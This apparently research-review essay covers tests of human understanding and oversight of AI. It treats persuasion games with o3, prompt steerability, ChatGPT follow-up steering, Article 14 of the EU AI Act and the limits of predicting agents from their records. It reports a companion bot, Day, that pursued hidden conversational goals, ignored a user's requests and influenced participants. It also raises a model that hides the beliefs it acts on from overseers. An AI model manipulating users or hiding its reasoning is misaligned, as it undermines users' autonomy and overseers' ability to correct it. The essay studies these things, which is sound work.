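Against the bot, people beat both benchmarks when its values were hidden. People lost most games, but a minority of people won every game they played, so the task is possible. Surprisingly, people did no better when they could see the bot's values and knowledge, so finding these out can't have been their main difficulty. They apparently struggled to work out which facts to reveal, which takes some arithmetic, and o3 did this far better.

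When the bot's values were hidden, o3 did no better than random. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. In one game, it began by saying that A would bring faster development and more public trust, that B would slow development and that C would reduce trust. It didn't ask about the bot's values until its fourth message, and it then learned that the bot disliked both faster development and public trust. Every fact it had revealed had therefore counted against A. It next argued that faster progress would bring regulation sooner, but this argument had no effect on the bot.

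The researchers conclude that people were using a causal model of what the bot believed and wanted, while o3 was matching situations to familiar arguments. They acknowledge that o3 may instead have struggled to plan several steps ahead, or to deal with a partner that gives such limited responses. GPT-4o also had to classify each message as a question or a disclosure before the bot could respond, and its mistakes would have affected some games.

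Winning with the values hidden is fairly good evidence that a human player understands the bot, because she has to learn something about this particular bot and choose a message based on it. But the game hides only the bot's state. Players can read its rule in one of its stock replies, which states that it will choose the best proposal given what it knows. Clegg's players, by contrast, could see his attitude on every turn but not the rule that changed it, and Ana's bot may hide both its state and its rule.

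### Why people are easier to steer than the bot

In the second experiment, people took the bot's role, with assigned values and partial information, and earned a bonus for making the best choice. In the third, they used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. As the table shows, when the values were hidden, o3 now persuaded people about as often as human players did, and when the values were shown, it did so significantly more often.

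It did so while asking almost nothing. These are the averages per game when the target's values were hidden:

| Target | Questions, people | Questions, o3 | Facts revealed, people | Facts revealed, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6.1 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| People with assigned values | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| People with their own values | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

Human players also stopped asking questions once their target was a person. These targets often volunteered what they wanted to know or cared about, so players had less need to ask.

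But most of the successes depended on something other than volunteered information. The researchers calculated what the bot would have chosen given the facts that players revealed in the second experiment. With the values hidden, human players would have persuaded it in 2% of games, compared with the 34% they actually won. For o3, the figures were 2% and 51%.

Judged by their assigned values and all the facts, the targets' choices were better than the bot's would have been in 19% of games and worse in none. Some of the difference comes from ties, where the bot always kept its first preference but a person with nothing to lose could go along with the other player. In the third experiment, players could also change what their targets cared about. In one conversation, o3 seems to have tried this by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

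The results with human targets are less certain than those with the bot. The researchers dropped half of the completed games in the second experiment and about 60% in the third, because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned or estimated values. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games. Still, the results show that a player can often steer a partner without knowing much about it, if the partner is cooperative or open to general arguments. Chatbots tend to be cooperative too. Ana might get her warm reply just by asking for one, which would show only that her bot follows requests.

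### What a model can produce and what a user can get

A user may also fail because the model can't produce what she wants. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate this from a failure to steer. They divide the gap between the best imaginable output and the one a user gets into two parts:

total gap = (best imaginable − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the user gets)

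The *producibility gap* is how far the model's best possible picture falls short of the ideal one because of the model's limits. The *steerability gap* is how far the user's final picture falls short of the model's best because of poor steering. If the ideal picture for her purpose would score 10, the model's best 8 and her final picture 5, the producibility gap is two points and the steerability gap is three.

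Vafa and colleagues measure the second part alone by having a model produce something, showing it to a person and asking the person to get the same model to make it again. The model can certainly produce it, so the first gap is zero. The task also specifies the user's goal, which is otherwise hard to know.

In the main study, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 pictures using ten image models. They had five attempts at each picture and saw the result of every prompt before writing the next. Other people judged how close the attempts came, and said they would be dissatisfied with 60% of the generated pictures and very satisfied with 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no progress.

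Some of this progress was luck, because anyone who makes several attempts will probably improve on the first. To measure how much, Vafa and colleagues had a language model write variations of each person's first prompt without seeing the goal or any of the pictures. When the model made as many attempts as the person, its best picture achieved 52% of the person's improvement from first picture to best. When it made 20 attempts, the best achieved 87%. Learning to steer can therefore explain at most about half of people's improvement.

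The problem was partly with the models. According to the judges, 54% of people's first prompts and 62% of their last ones described the goal better than they described the picture the model made from them. In those cases, the user had described the goal reasonably well and the model had not followed the description. A user who understood the system well might have known which words it tends to ignore, but five attempts gave people little chance to learn this.

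Randomness also limits how closely anyone can match the goal picture. Image models start from random noise, so even the prompt that made the goal picture would usually make a different one the second time. The result of rerunning that prompt would be a fairer upper limit than a perfect copy. When the researchers restricted one model to fewer random starting points, people steered it better, but it could produce a smaller range of pictures. In the extreme case, everyone would get a perfect control score with a model that can make only one picture.

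A smaller study, with 62 people, used text. Each person saw a news headline and a rewritten version of it, and had to get a language model to produce the rewrite. Their prompts couldn't include words that appeared only in the rewrite, so they couldn't just tell the model to repeat it. Judges were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last attempt was closer to the rewrite than the first only about half the time. The word ban makes this task harder than most real requests, but the results fit a finding that Vafa and colleagues cite from *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023). In that study, people without AI expertise struggled to make systematic progress when designing prompts for chatbots. The five language models in the headline study date from 2024, and current ones may follow such instructions better.

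### Choosing instead of describing

Vafa and colleagues then changed how people steer. After an initial prompt, the user writes nothing more. In each round, the system shows two variations of the current picture, and the user picks one or keeps what she has. She gets the same number of rounds as users who write prompts.

In the simplest version, the variations are random. A better version uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to decide how large the changes should be. It was trained on simulated users who always picked the picture closest to the goal. The system had no access to the goal, but it learned to adjust the size of its changes based on the round and whether the user had just accepted a suggestion.

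Five hundred people tried the different methods with an older image model. Some worked towards ordinary pictures and others towards abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe. Improvement is the rise in a computed similarity score from the first picture to the last.

| Method | Ordinary pictures: improvement | Ordinary pictures: share improved | Tile patterns: improvement | Tile patterns: share improved |
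|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing new prompts | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing among random variations | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing among trained variations | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

The trained variations more than doubled the improvement. Users didn't need to learn more about the model to get this gain, because they only had to see which picture was closer to the goal, whereas writing a prompt requires guessing what the model will do with it. If Ana's bot offered two draft replies each time and she picked the warmer one, she would probably pass her control test but learn very little about what makes the bot warm.

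### A chatbot with a plan of its own

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, 22 adults chatted for about a month with Day, a companion bot that, unlike the partners discussed so far, had goals for the conversation. Before each session, one language model read the whole chat history, updated a profile of the user and set the goals. A second model then chatted with the user, with the profile and goals in its instructions.

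Day's instructions also contained one of two strategies. Under the *vertical* strategy, Day stayed on a topic, asked probing questions and kept going when the user tried to deflect them. Under the *horizontal* strategy, it followed the user's cues, changed topics often and claimed to get bored. The researchers switched from vertical to horizontal on 22 July and back on 22 August. Eighteen participants talked with both versions, and no participant knew about the strategies until the end.

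Half of the participants had tested what Day could do, and many also tried to direct it. One answered its questions with her own so that it "would work for me, not me for him". Another took over as interviewer and found that Day went along with it. Others switched languages or ended a session when it annoyed them.

These attempts sometimes failed. One woman asked Day to refer to her "partner" instead of her "boyfriend", but it kept using "boyfriend" and said "partner" was too formal. She also tried to change the subject from law school, but Day kept returning to it. She said the questions came so fast that she had no time to organise the conversation herself.

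Day also influenced the participants, twelve of whom acted on its suggestions. One went to a bookstore with his girlfriend because Day had proposed it, and others stopped mid-chat to meditate. One man stopped telling Day absurd stories because he felt he was being mean to someone.

At the end, the researchers interviewed each participant for about 40 minutes. Participants reread their own chats, then saw extracts from other people's, and finally saw Day's profile of them and its stored memories, goals and strategy. Eleven of the 22 became more critical of moments when Day had seemed to adapt to them. One had believed that it "learned I didn't want to go deeper", then found out that the horizontal version never went deeper with anyone. Three laughed at themselves for having changed how they wrote to try to influence it.

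A control test could go wrong in the same way. Day would probably have changed the subject anyway, but because this participant didn't want to go deeper, it was natural to think that Day was responding to their reluctance. Anyone who tried a new approach around 22 July could have made the same mistake, because Day's behaviour changed that week whatever they did.

The reveal doesn't prove that such participants had no influence. The horizontal instructions also told Day to follow the user's cues, and its notes on each user changed between sessions. Sixteen participants still thought afterwards that it had adapted to them, and some may have been right. To check, the researchers would have had to replay conversations with different answers from the user. They weren't trying to measure control and didn't score anyone's success or predictions. Their participants were also few and mostly young,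 and knew that researchers might read their chats.

Learning the strategy did give people a better idea of what they wanted to control. Twelve asked for settings of their own, such as a way to stop Day from digging deep when they were tired. Others didn't care how Day worked. One compared it to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without understanding it.

### Who follows whom

Day was built to pursue goals, but ordinary chatbots also suggest where a conversation should go next. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often users follow these suggestions. It used about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026, donated by 300 people who had requested their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law.

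Karnam and colleagues count it as an attempt to steer when ChatGPT ends a message with a follow-up question or a request for more information. They sort each exchange by what the user does next:

- *Entailed*: the user accepts the proposed follow-up or gives the information.
- *Contradicted*: ChatGPT attempts to steer, but the user doesn't follow.
- *Neutral*: ChatGPT makes no attempt.

A conversation counts as entailed if at least one of its exchanges is entailed. If none is entailed but at least one is contradicted, the conversation counts as contradicted. Otherwise it counts as neutral. Conversations with only one exchange are excluded because they have no later reply to examine.

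| | Entailed | Contradicted | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 18.3% | 24.6% | 57.1% |
| Conversations | 30.1% | 30.2% | 39.7% |

When ChatGPT tried to steer, users followed about 43% of the time. They followed more often when they treated it as a companion (42% of conversations entailed) than when they used it as an assistant (34%) or an adviser (25%).

The share of entailed conversations rose from about 11% before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost 50% later. Longer conversations may explain part of this rise, because a single entailed exchange is enough for the whole conversation to be labeled entailed. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and its labels for steering were correct 75% of the time in a sample that people checked.

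A user can stay in control during an entailed exchange. If a user asks for a weather forecast, ChatGPT asks which city, and she answers, Karnam and colleagues count her as successfully steered, even though she is getting exactly what she wanted. To measure ChatGPT's influence, an experimenter would have to remove the follow-up question and see whether the conversation went differently.

The bot's suggestions create a different problem for a test of Ana's control. Suppose her bot turns curt and then asks, "Would you prefer a friendlier tone?" She says yes and gets the warm reply she wanted, but only by accepting the bot's suggestion, much as people did when they picked from the suggested pictures. An experimenter who counts only warm replies will give her the same score as someone who knew how to bring about the change.

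### Reading a control score

An experimenter can borrow the idea of blind rewriting to measure how much of Ana's success is due to her. He takes messages written by people who had no particular goal and sends them to fresh copies of the bot. If those messages get a warm reply within five turns in 70% of conversations, and Ana's get one in 80%, her steering raised her success rate by about ten percentage points. This comparison also accounts for a bot that becomes warmer by itself or offers to be friendlier.

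Those ten points could still come from a habit. Ana, for instance, always told long childhood stories to the bot that was warm to any long message. Asking her to get a curt reply wouldn't expose her mistake, because she would write a short message about her job and succeed again. The experimenter has to rule out her usual method, perhaps by asking her to get a warm reply while writing only about her job. Someone who knows that length matters will write a long message about work. Ana thinks the topic matters, so she will expect to fail and has no reason to write at length.

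A low score is just as hard to interpret, since people who could see everything about the persuasion bot still led it to the right proposal in only 22% of games. The experimenter can learn more if Ana predicts the bot's reply before she sends each message. If her predictions are right but she still misses the target, she may understand the bot well but be unable to find a message that works, or there may be no such message. If she predicts curt replies and gets the warm ones she was aiming for, she has reached the target without understanding why her messages worked.

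## What the tests show about human oversight

Ana loses little if she misjudges her bot, but other people supervise AI systems as part of their job, and some laws depend on their noticing problems and stepping in. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, lists what overseers of "high-risk" systems must be able to do. These systems include AI for remote biometric identification and AI built into certain regulated products. A companion chatbot like Ana's would probably not count, so the experiments are relevant to the Act only for the abilities they measure.

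### What an overseer must be able to do

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that lets its overseers do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each corresponds, at least loosely, to a test.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Prediction |
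| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | None of the three, but a comparison of confidence with accuracy would help |
| Interpret its output correctly | Explanation, in part |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Prediction, especially of errors |
| Intervene in its operation or stop it | Control |

Prediction tests match the task of noticing unexpected performance fairly well, since people can only notice it if they expected something else. Explanation tests are a weaker match for the task of interpreting output. Suppose a hiring system gives an applicant 70 out of 100. The overseer has to know whether this means a 70% chance of doing well in the job or a better score than 70% of applicants. An explanation test would cover something else, such as which part of the application raised the score.

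Overriding an output doesn't require skill at steering the system. To reject a hiring recommendation, an overseer only has to see that it is wrong and have the authority to reject it. Being aware of over-reliance isn't enough, because a person can know about this bias and still accept wrong answers. Counting the errors she catches would be more informative. In the law-exam experiment, even the students with the most helpful explanations left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

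Article 14 sets no minimum standard for these abilities and no procedure for checking whether an overseer has them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers (the organisations that use a system) must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither duty applies yet. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. A system already on the market before the relevant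 start date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The amending regulation gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Such standards could spell out what it takes to "properly understand" a system, and the people drafting them still have time to draw on tests of what people can do.

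### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a more systematic list. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has all of the following:

- *causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
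- *epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including the system's state, the ways she could intervene and what each would do
- *self-control*: she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out
- *fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk

A control test measures causal power and epistemic access together, so a low score doesn't show which is missing. Ana knows everything she needs to about the bot that turns curt after ten messages, but she has no causal power over it. In the persuasion game, players had the causal power to win because a winning set of facts always existed, but most didn't find one. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. An overseer who has only these may believe she is in control and not discover otherwise until she needs to intervene.

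Short experiments reveal little about an overseer's self-control or intentions. Most volunteers can concentrate for ten minutes, but someone who watches a fleet of driverless cars all day may be unable to stay focused. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to the design of the job, which should be stimulating and leave the overseer some autonomy.

Intentions can also affect what people learn. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who uses an AI system to find the best job candidates and also has to check it for unfairness. They worry that the first role will distort how she carries out the second. She may also learn less about how the system behaves than a colleague whose only task is to study it, since Geddes's students hardly ever worked out Clegg's rule when they also had a target to reach.

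The conditions may also influence one another. In a drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice about what to do felt less knowledgeable than those who had a choice, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. Earlier experiments found that such feelings are a poor guide to what people know, but someone who thinks her actions make no difference has little reason to keep learning about the system.

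Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in Article 14. Its powers to override and stop a system require causal power and self-control, and its duties to understand the system and interpret its output require epistemic access. But they point out that the article doesn't mention the system's input, which an overseer may need to understand as much as its output.

Some critics doubt that people can oversee AI systems at all. Some of these critics want evidence that people can oversee a type of system before the law relies on them to do so. Tests of prediction, explanation and control could supply part of that evidence.

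### When to press the stop button

Clegg's players had to take his current attitude into account, but a working stop button stops the system whatever state it is in. A person can therefore use it without any mental model, and would get full marks on a control test whose only goal was to stop the system. An overseer has to know more if stopping can itself do harm. Article 14 requires a halt "in a safe state", but a drone that switches off in mid-air will fall.

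Deciding when to press the button is harder, because the overseer has to predict what the system would do if she left it alone. Suppose that each stop costs 1, the harm costs 20, and a stop always prevents the harm. She should press the button whenever she puts the chance of harm above one in 20. Suppose also that 20 of every 1,000 runs would end in harm. These invented figures show what different overseers would cost:

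| Overseer | Harmful runs stopped (of 20) | Harmless runs stopped (of 980) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Never presses | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Predicts well | 16 | 49 | 145 |
| Predicts poorly | 8 | 196 | 444 |

The overseer who predicts poorly still does better than chance, since she stops 40% of harmful runs and only 20% of harmless ones. But she does more damage than someone who never stops a run. To be useful, an overseer therefore has to beat chance on a prediction test by a margin that depends on how rare the harm is and how much damage a needless stop does.

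An overseer also has to act in time. AutumnBench's change-detection task gives partial credit for late answers and usually none for early ones. For an overseer, acting late would often be worse than acting early, since a needless stop may waste an hour while a late one may be useless. Someone who scored well on the task by waiting until she was sure could therefore be bad at stopping a system. Sterz and colleagues add that an overseer who has only a split second to override an output may lose her power to affect the outcome as well as her chance to think.

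Some designs leave less of this decision to the overseer. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of answers with at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. For certain tasks, this gives more accurate decisions than letting the person choose freely. The person no longer has to guess when the system is unsure, but never sees the cases where it proposed a single answer and was wrong.

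### What a full record of behaviour leaves open

An overseer might hope to make up for a poor mental model by studying a long record of what the system has done. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what even a complete record can establish. They start from these assumptions:

- The AI has a world model, a set of cause-and-effect relations from which it works out what its decisions will do.
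- It is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the setting where the observer has watched it.
- It takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model.
- The observer knows how often each outcome followed each possible decision, and what utility it brought, but can't see the world model.

In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. It makes one choice for all patients and tries to get as many as possible to recover. Blood pressure affects recovery too. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is. A hospital now wants to use the AI for people who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Two AIs could agree on everything in the record and still disagree about these new patients:

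| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | Works without the drug (both AIs' models) | Works with the drug (first AI's model) | Works with the drug (second AI's model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B | B | B |
| 2 | Poor | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | Good | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B | A |
| Patients who recover | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

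Both AIs choose B without the drug. With the drug, the first still chooses B, but the second switches to A. Their models differ only for types 2, 3 and 5, the patients whose blood pressure used to be poor. The record doesn't show how these patients respond to treatment when their blood pressure is good, so it can't show which model an AI has.

The general result follows from the same reasoning. To rule out a decision in the new setting, the observer has to show that some other decision is better under every world model that fits the record. Let z be the condition that the new setting imposes on everyone, here good blood pressure. The record shows how patients who already had z responded. For everyone else, the observer must allow for the possibility that decision d always fails and decision d* always works. If the outcome is simply success or failure and the AI knows nothing about the individual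 patient, d is certain to beat d* only when

P_d(z, success) > P_d*(z, success) + 1 − P_d*(z)

which is the same as

P_d(z, success) + P_d*(z, failure) > 1

Here P_d(z, success) is the share of all patients given treatment d who both had z and recovered. For B against A, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and for A against B it is 0.2 + 0 = 0.2. Neither sum is above 1, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

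This condition is hard to meet. If the decision doesn't affect how often z occurs, the sum can exceed 1 only when z already occurred in more than half of cases. Only 40% of the patients had good blood pressure, so no pattern of recoveries could have met the condition. A record is most useful for predicting behaviour in settings that were already common.

Subtracting 1 from the first sum gives −0.4, which means that the AI might consider B up to 40 percentage points worse than A. Weaker assumptions widen this range. If the AI's beliefs may differ slightly from the record, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, the limit falls to −0.55. If the AI is pursuing its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that at least 90% of patients who recover also count as healthy by that idea, the limit falls to −0.64. If the observer knows of no connection between recovery and the AI's idea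 of health, it falls to −1, so the observer learns nothing from the record. The limit also falls to −1 if the AI learns that blood pressure will work differently from now on but not in what way.

Article 14 is also meant to protect fundamental rights, and a record of the AI's behaviour is even less helpful for this. Bellot and colleagues adapt a definition by which a decision is fair to someone if the AI expects the same outcome for him as it would if he belonged to another group. Suppose the average outcome for people like him is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any difference between −0.6 and 0.4 in the expected outcomes then fits the record. This range always includes zero and is one point wide, so behaviour alone can never show that the AI intends to be unfair, or that it is close to fair. An overseer can still compare how different groups fare, which may matter more to the people affected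 than what the AI expects.

All these limits describe the worst case, and outside knowledge can narrow them. Suppose a doctor knows that good blood pressure never makes a treatment fail that would otherwise have worked, and is sure that the AI has learned this too. That rules out both models in the table, because in both, B fails type 2 patients once they take the drug. B could then be at most 20 points worse than A, instead of 40, though the doctor still wouldn't know which the AI will choose. A more direct remedy is to try the AI in the new setting before relying on it there. Bellot and colleagues prove that watching an AI in more settings narrows the limits.

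### One belief behind many answers

Real language models may behave more regularly than the worst case allows. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could predict how a model responds to many questions about the same case. In 500 cases from each of three areas, the model had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result. It answered 16 prompts about each case. Three asked in different ways how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease, and 13 required a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test the patient.

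Smolin and Wilder assume that one hidden number, z, lies behind all 16 answers, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For decision j,

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). The value of βⱼ has to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Together, αⱼ and βⱼ determine the belief at which the model switches from no to yes and how sharply it switches. If αⱼ = 0 and βⱼ = 2, a model with a belief of 50% says yes half of the time, and one with a belief of 80% says yes 94% of the time.

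Smolin and Wilder estimated these values from one set of cases, then tested predictions on new cases. They inferred z from the model's three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were harder to predict. Their probability threshold for saying yes was often higher when the decision was framed as a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent. The strongest models showed little of this effect, and predictions about them remained accurate for prompt types and areas not used in the estimates.

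For the best models, one stated probability provided over 90% of the improvement over chance that all the other answers together provided. If this holds in practice, an overseer who wants to know whether such a model will recommend a kidney test can learn most of what she needs by asking it how likely the patient is to have the disease. This question is about the patient rather than the model's own behaviour, which earlier experiments found that models forecast poorly.

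These results are compatible with Bellot and colleagues' limits because Smolin and Wilder always have some of the model's answers about the case they want to predict, while Bellot and colleagues' observer has only a record from other settings. That observer could learn much more by asking the medical AI what share of patients would recover on each treatment once they take the drug. The first AI would answer 20% for A and 80% for B, the second 80% and 40%, and she would know what each would choose. But this works only if the AI reports the beliefs it acts on. Smolin and Wilder's models had no obvious reason to hide their beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a model that had one.

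The result also doesn't show that a person could make these predictions. The predictor was a statistical program that had seen about 320 cases from each model in each area, or some 5,000 answers. The decisions were also single yes-or-no choices, whereas an overseer may have to follow a long series of actions. A model that is confidently wrong about a patient will predictably give the wrong recommendation, so knowing what it will recommend doesn't help an overseer catch the mistake.

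### From a short experiment to a working overseer

Nearly all the people in the experiments were students or online volunteers. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent and trained, so they could do considerably better. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen a system's errors during training were better at spotting them later. They also expect a doctor who knows a disease well to recognise a wrong diagnosis more readily. But they note that the benefits of training have been inconsistent. General experience seems to be a poor substitute for training. Students who were better at landing the simulated spaceship were no better at predicting the AI pilot, and people who often used AI tools were no better at predicting GPT-4o's choices. Training should therefore cover the failures of the particular system. Asking overseers to predict what the system will do in cases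 they haven't seen would show whether the training had worked.

With some exceptions for policing and border control, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it. If each of them wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, both will confirm only 9% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 30% if they are fooled by the same matches. The experiments give some reason to expect shared mistakes, since people tend to bring the same assumptions about human behaviour to a machine. A test of two overseers should therefore check how often they are wrong about the same cases.

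Overseers also have months to learn what a volunteer must learn in minutes. More time brings more evidence, but much of it may be repetitive. Buchner and colleagues' students saw few different situations once they could keep the sugar factory on target, and someone who oversees a system that works well will likewise see few failures. After 300 cases without an error, an overseer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. Sterz and colleagues add that when a system rarely fails, people reasonably turn their attention to other tasks, and a long run without trouble can make them careless. Mistakes can also persist, as they did for the participant who misread Day's strategy for weeks.

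The experiments also give each person one partner at a time, while an overseer may be responsible for many agents. If each agent takes 100 actions a day and each action takes a minute to check, an overseer working eight hours can check every action of at most four agents. With 100 agents, she can check about one action in 20. Sterz and colleagues suggest using a tool to select which outputs she reviews. She then has to know what the tool tends to miss, as well as how the agents behave.

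Many agents may be copies of the same model, so learning about one copy helps to predict the others, but only to a limited degree. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then collected several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning that the copies started from. Answers from one copy helped to predict another copy's answers, but answers from the same copy were generally better predictors.

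Interacting agents can also do things that neither does alone. Without its random steps, a copy of Clegg that keeps getting the same reply from a person swings back and forth around that reply. But if two such copies answer each other, with the first starting at 6 and the second at 7, the first moves to 2 × 7 − 6 = 8, the second to 2 × 8 − 7 = 9, and they climb until both are Loving. If the first starts at 7 and the second at 6, they sink until both are Very Rude. Someone who had tested each copy only with steady replies would not have seen either pattern. An experiment on whether an overseer understands a group of agents would have to let her explore the group and then test her on what the agents do together.
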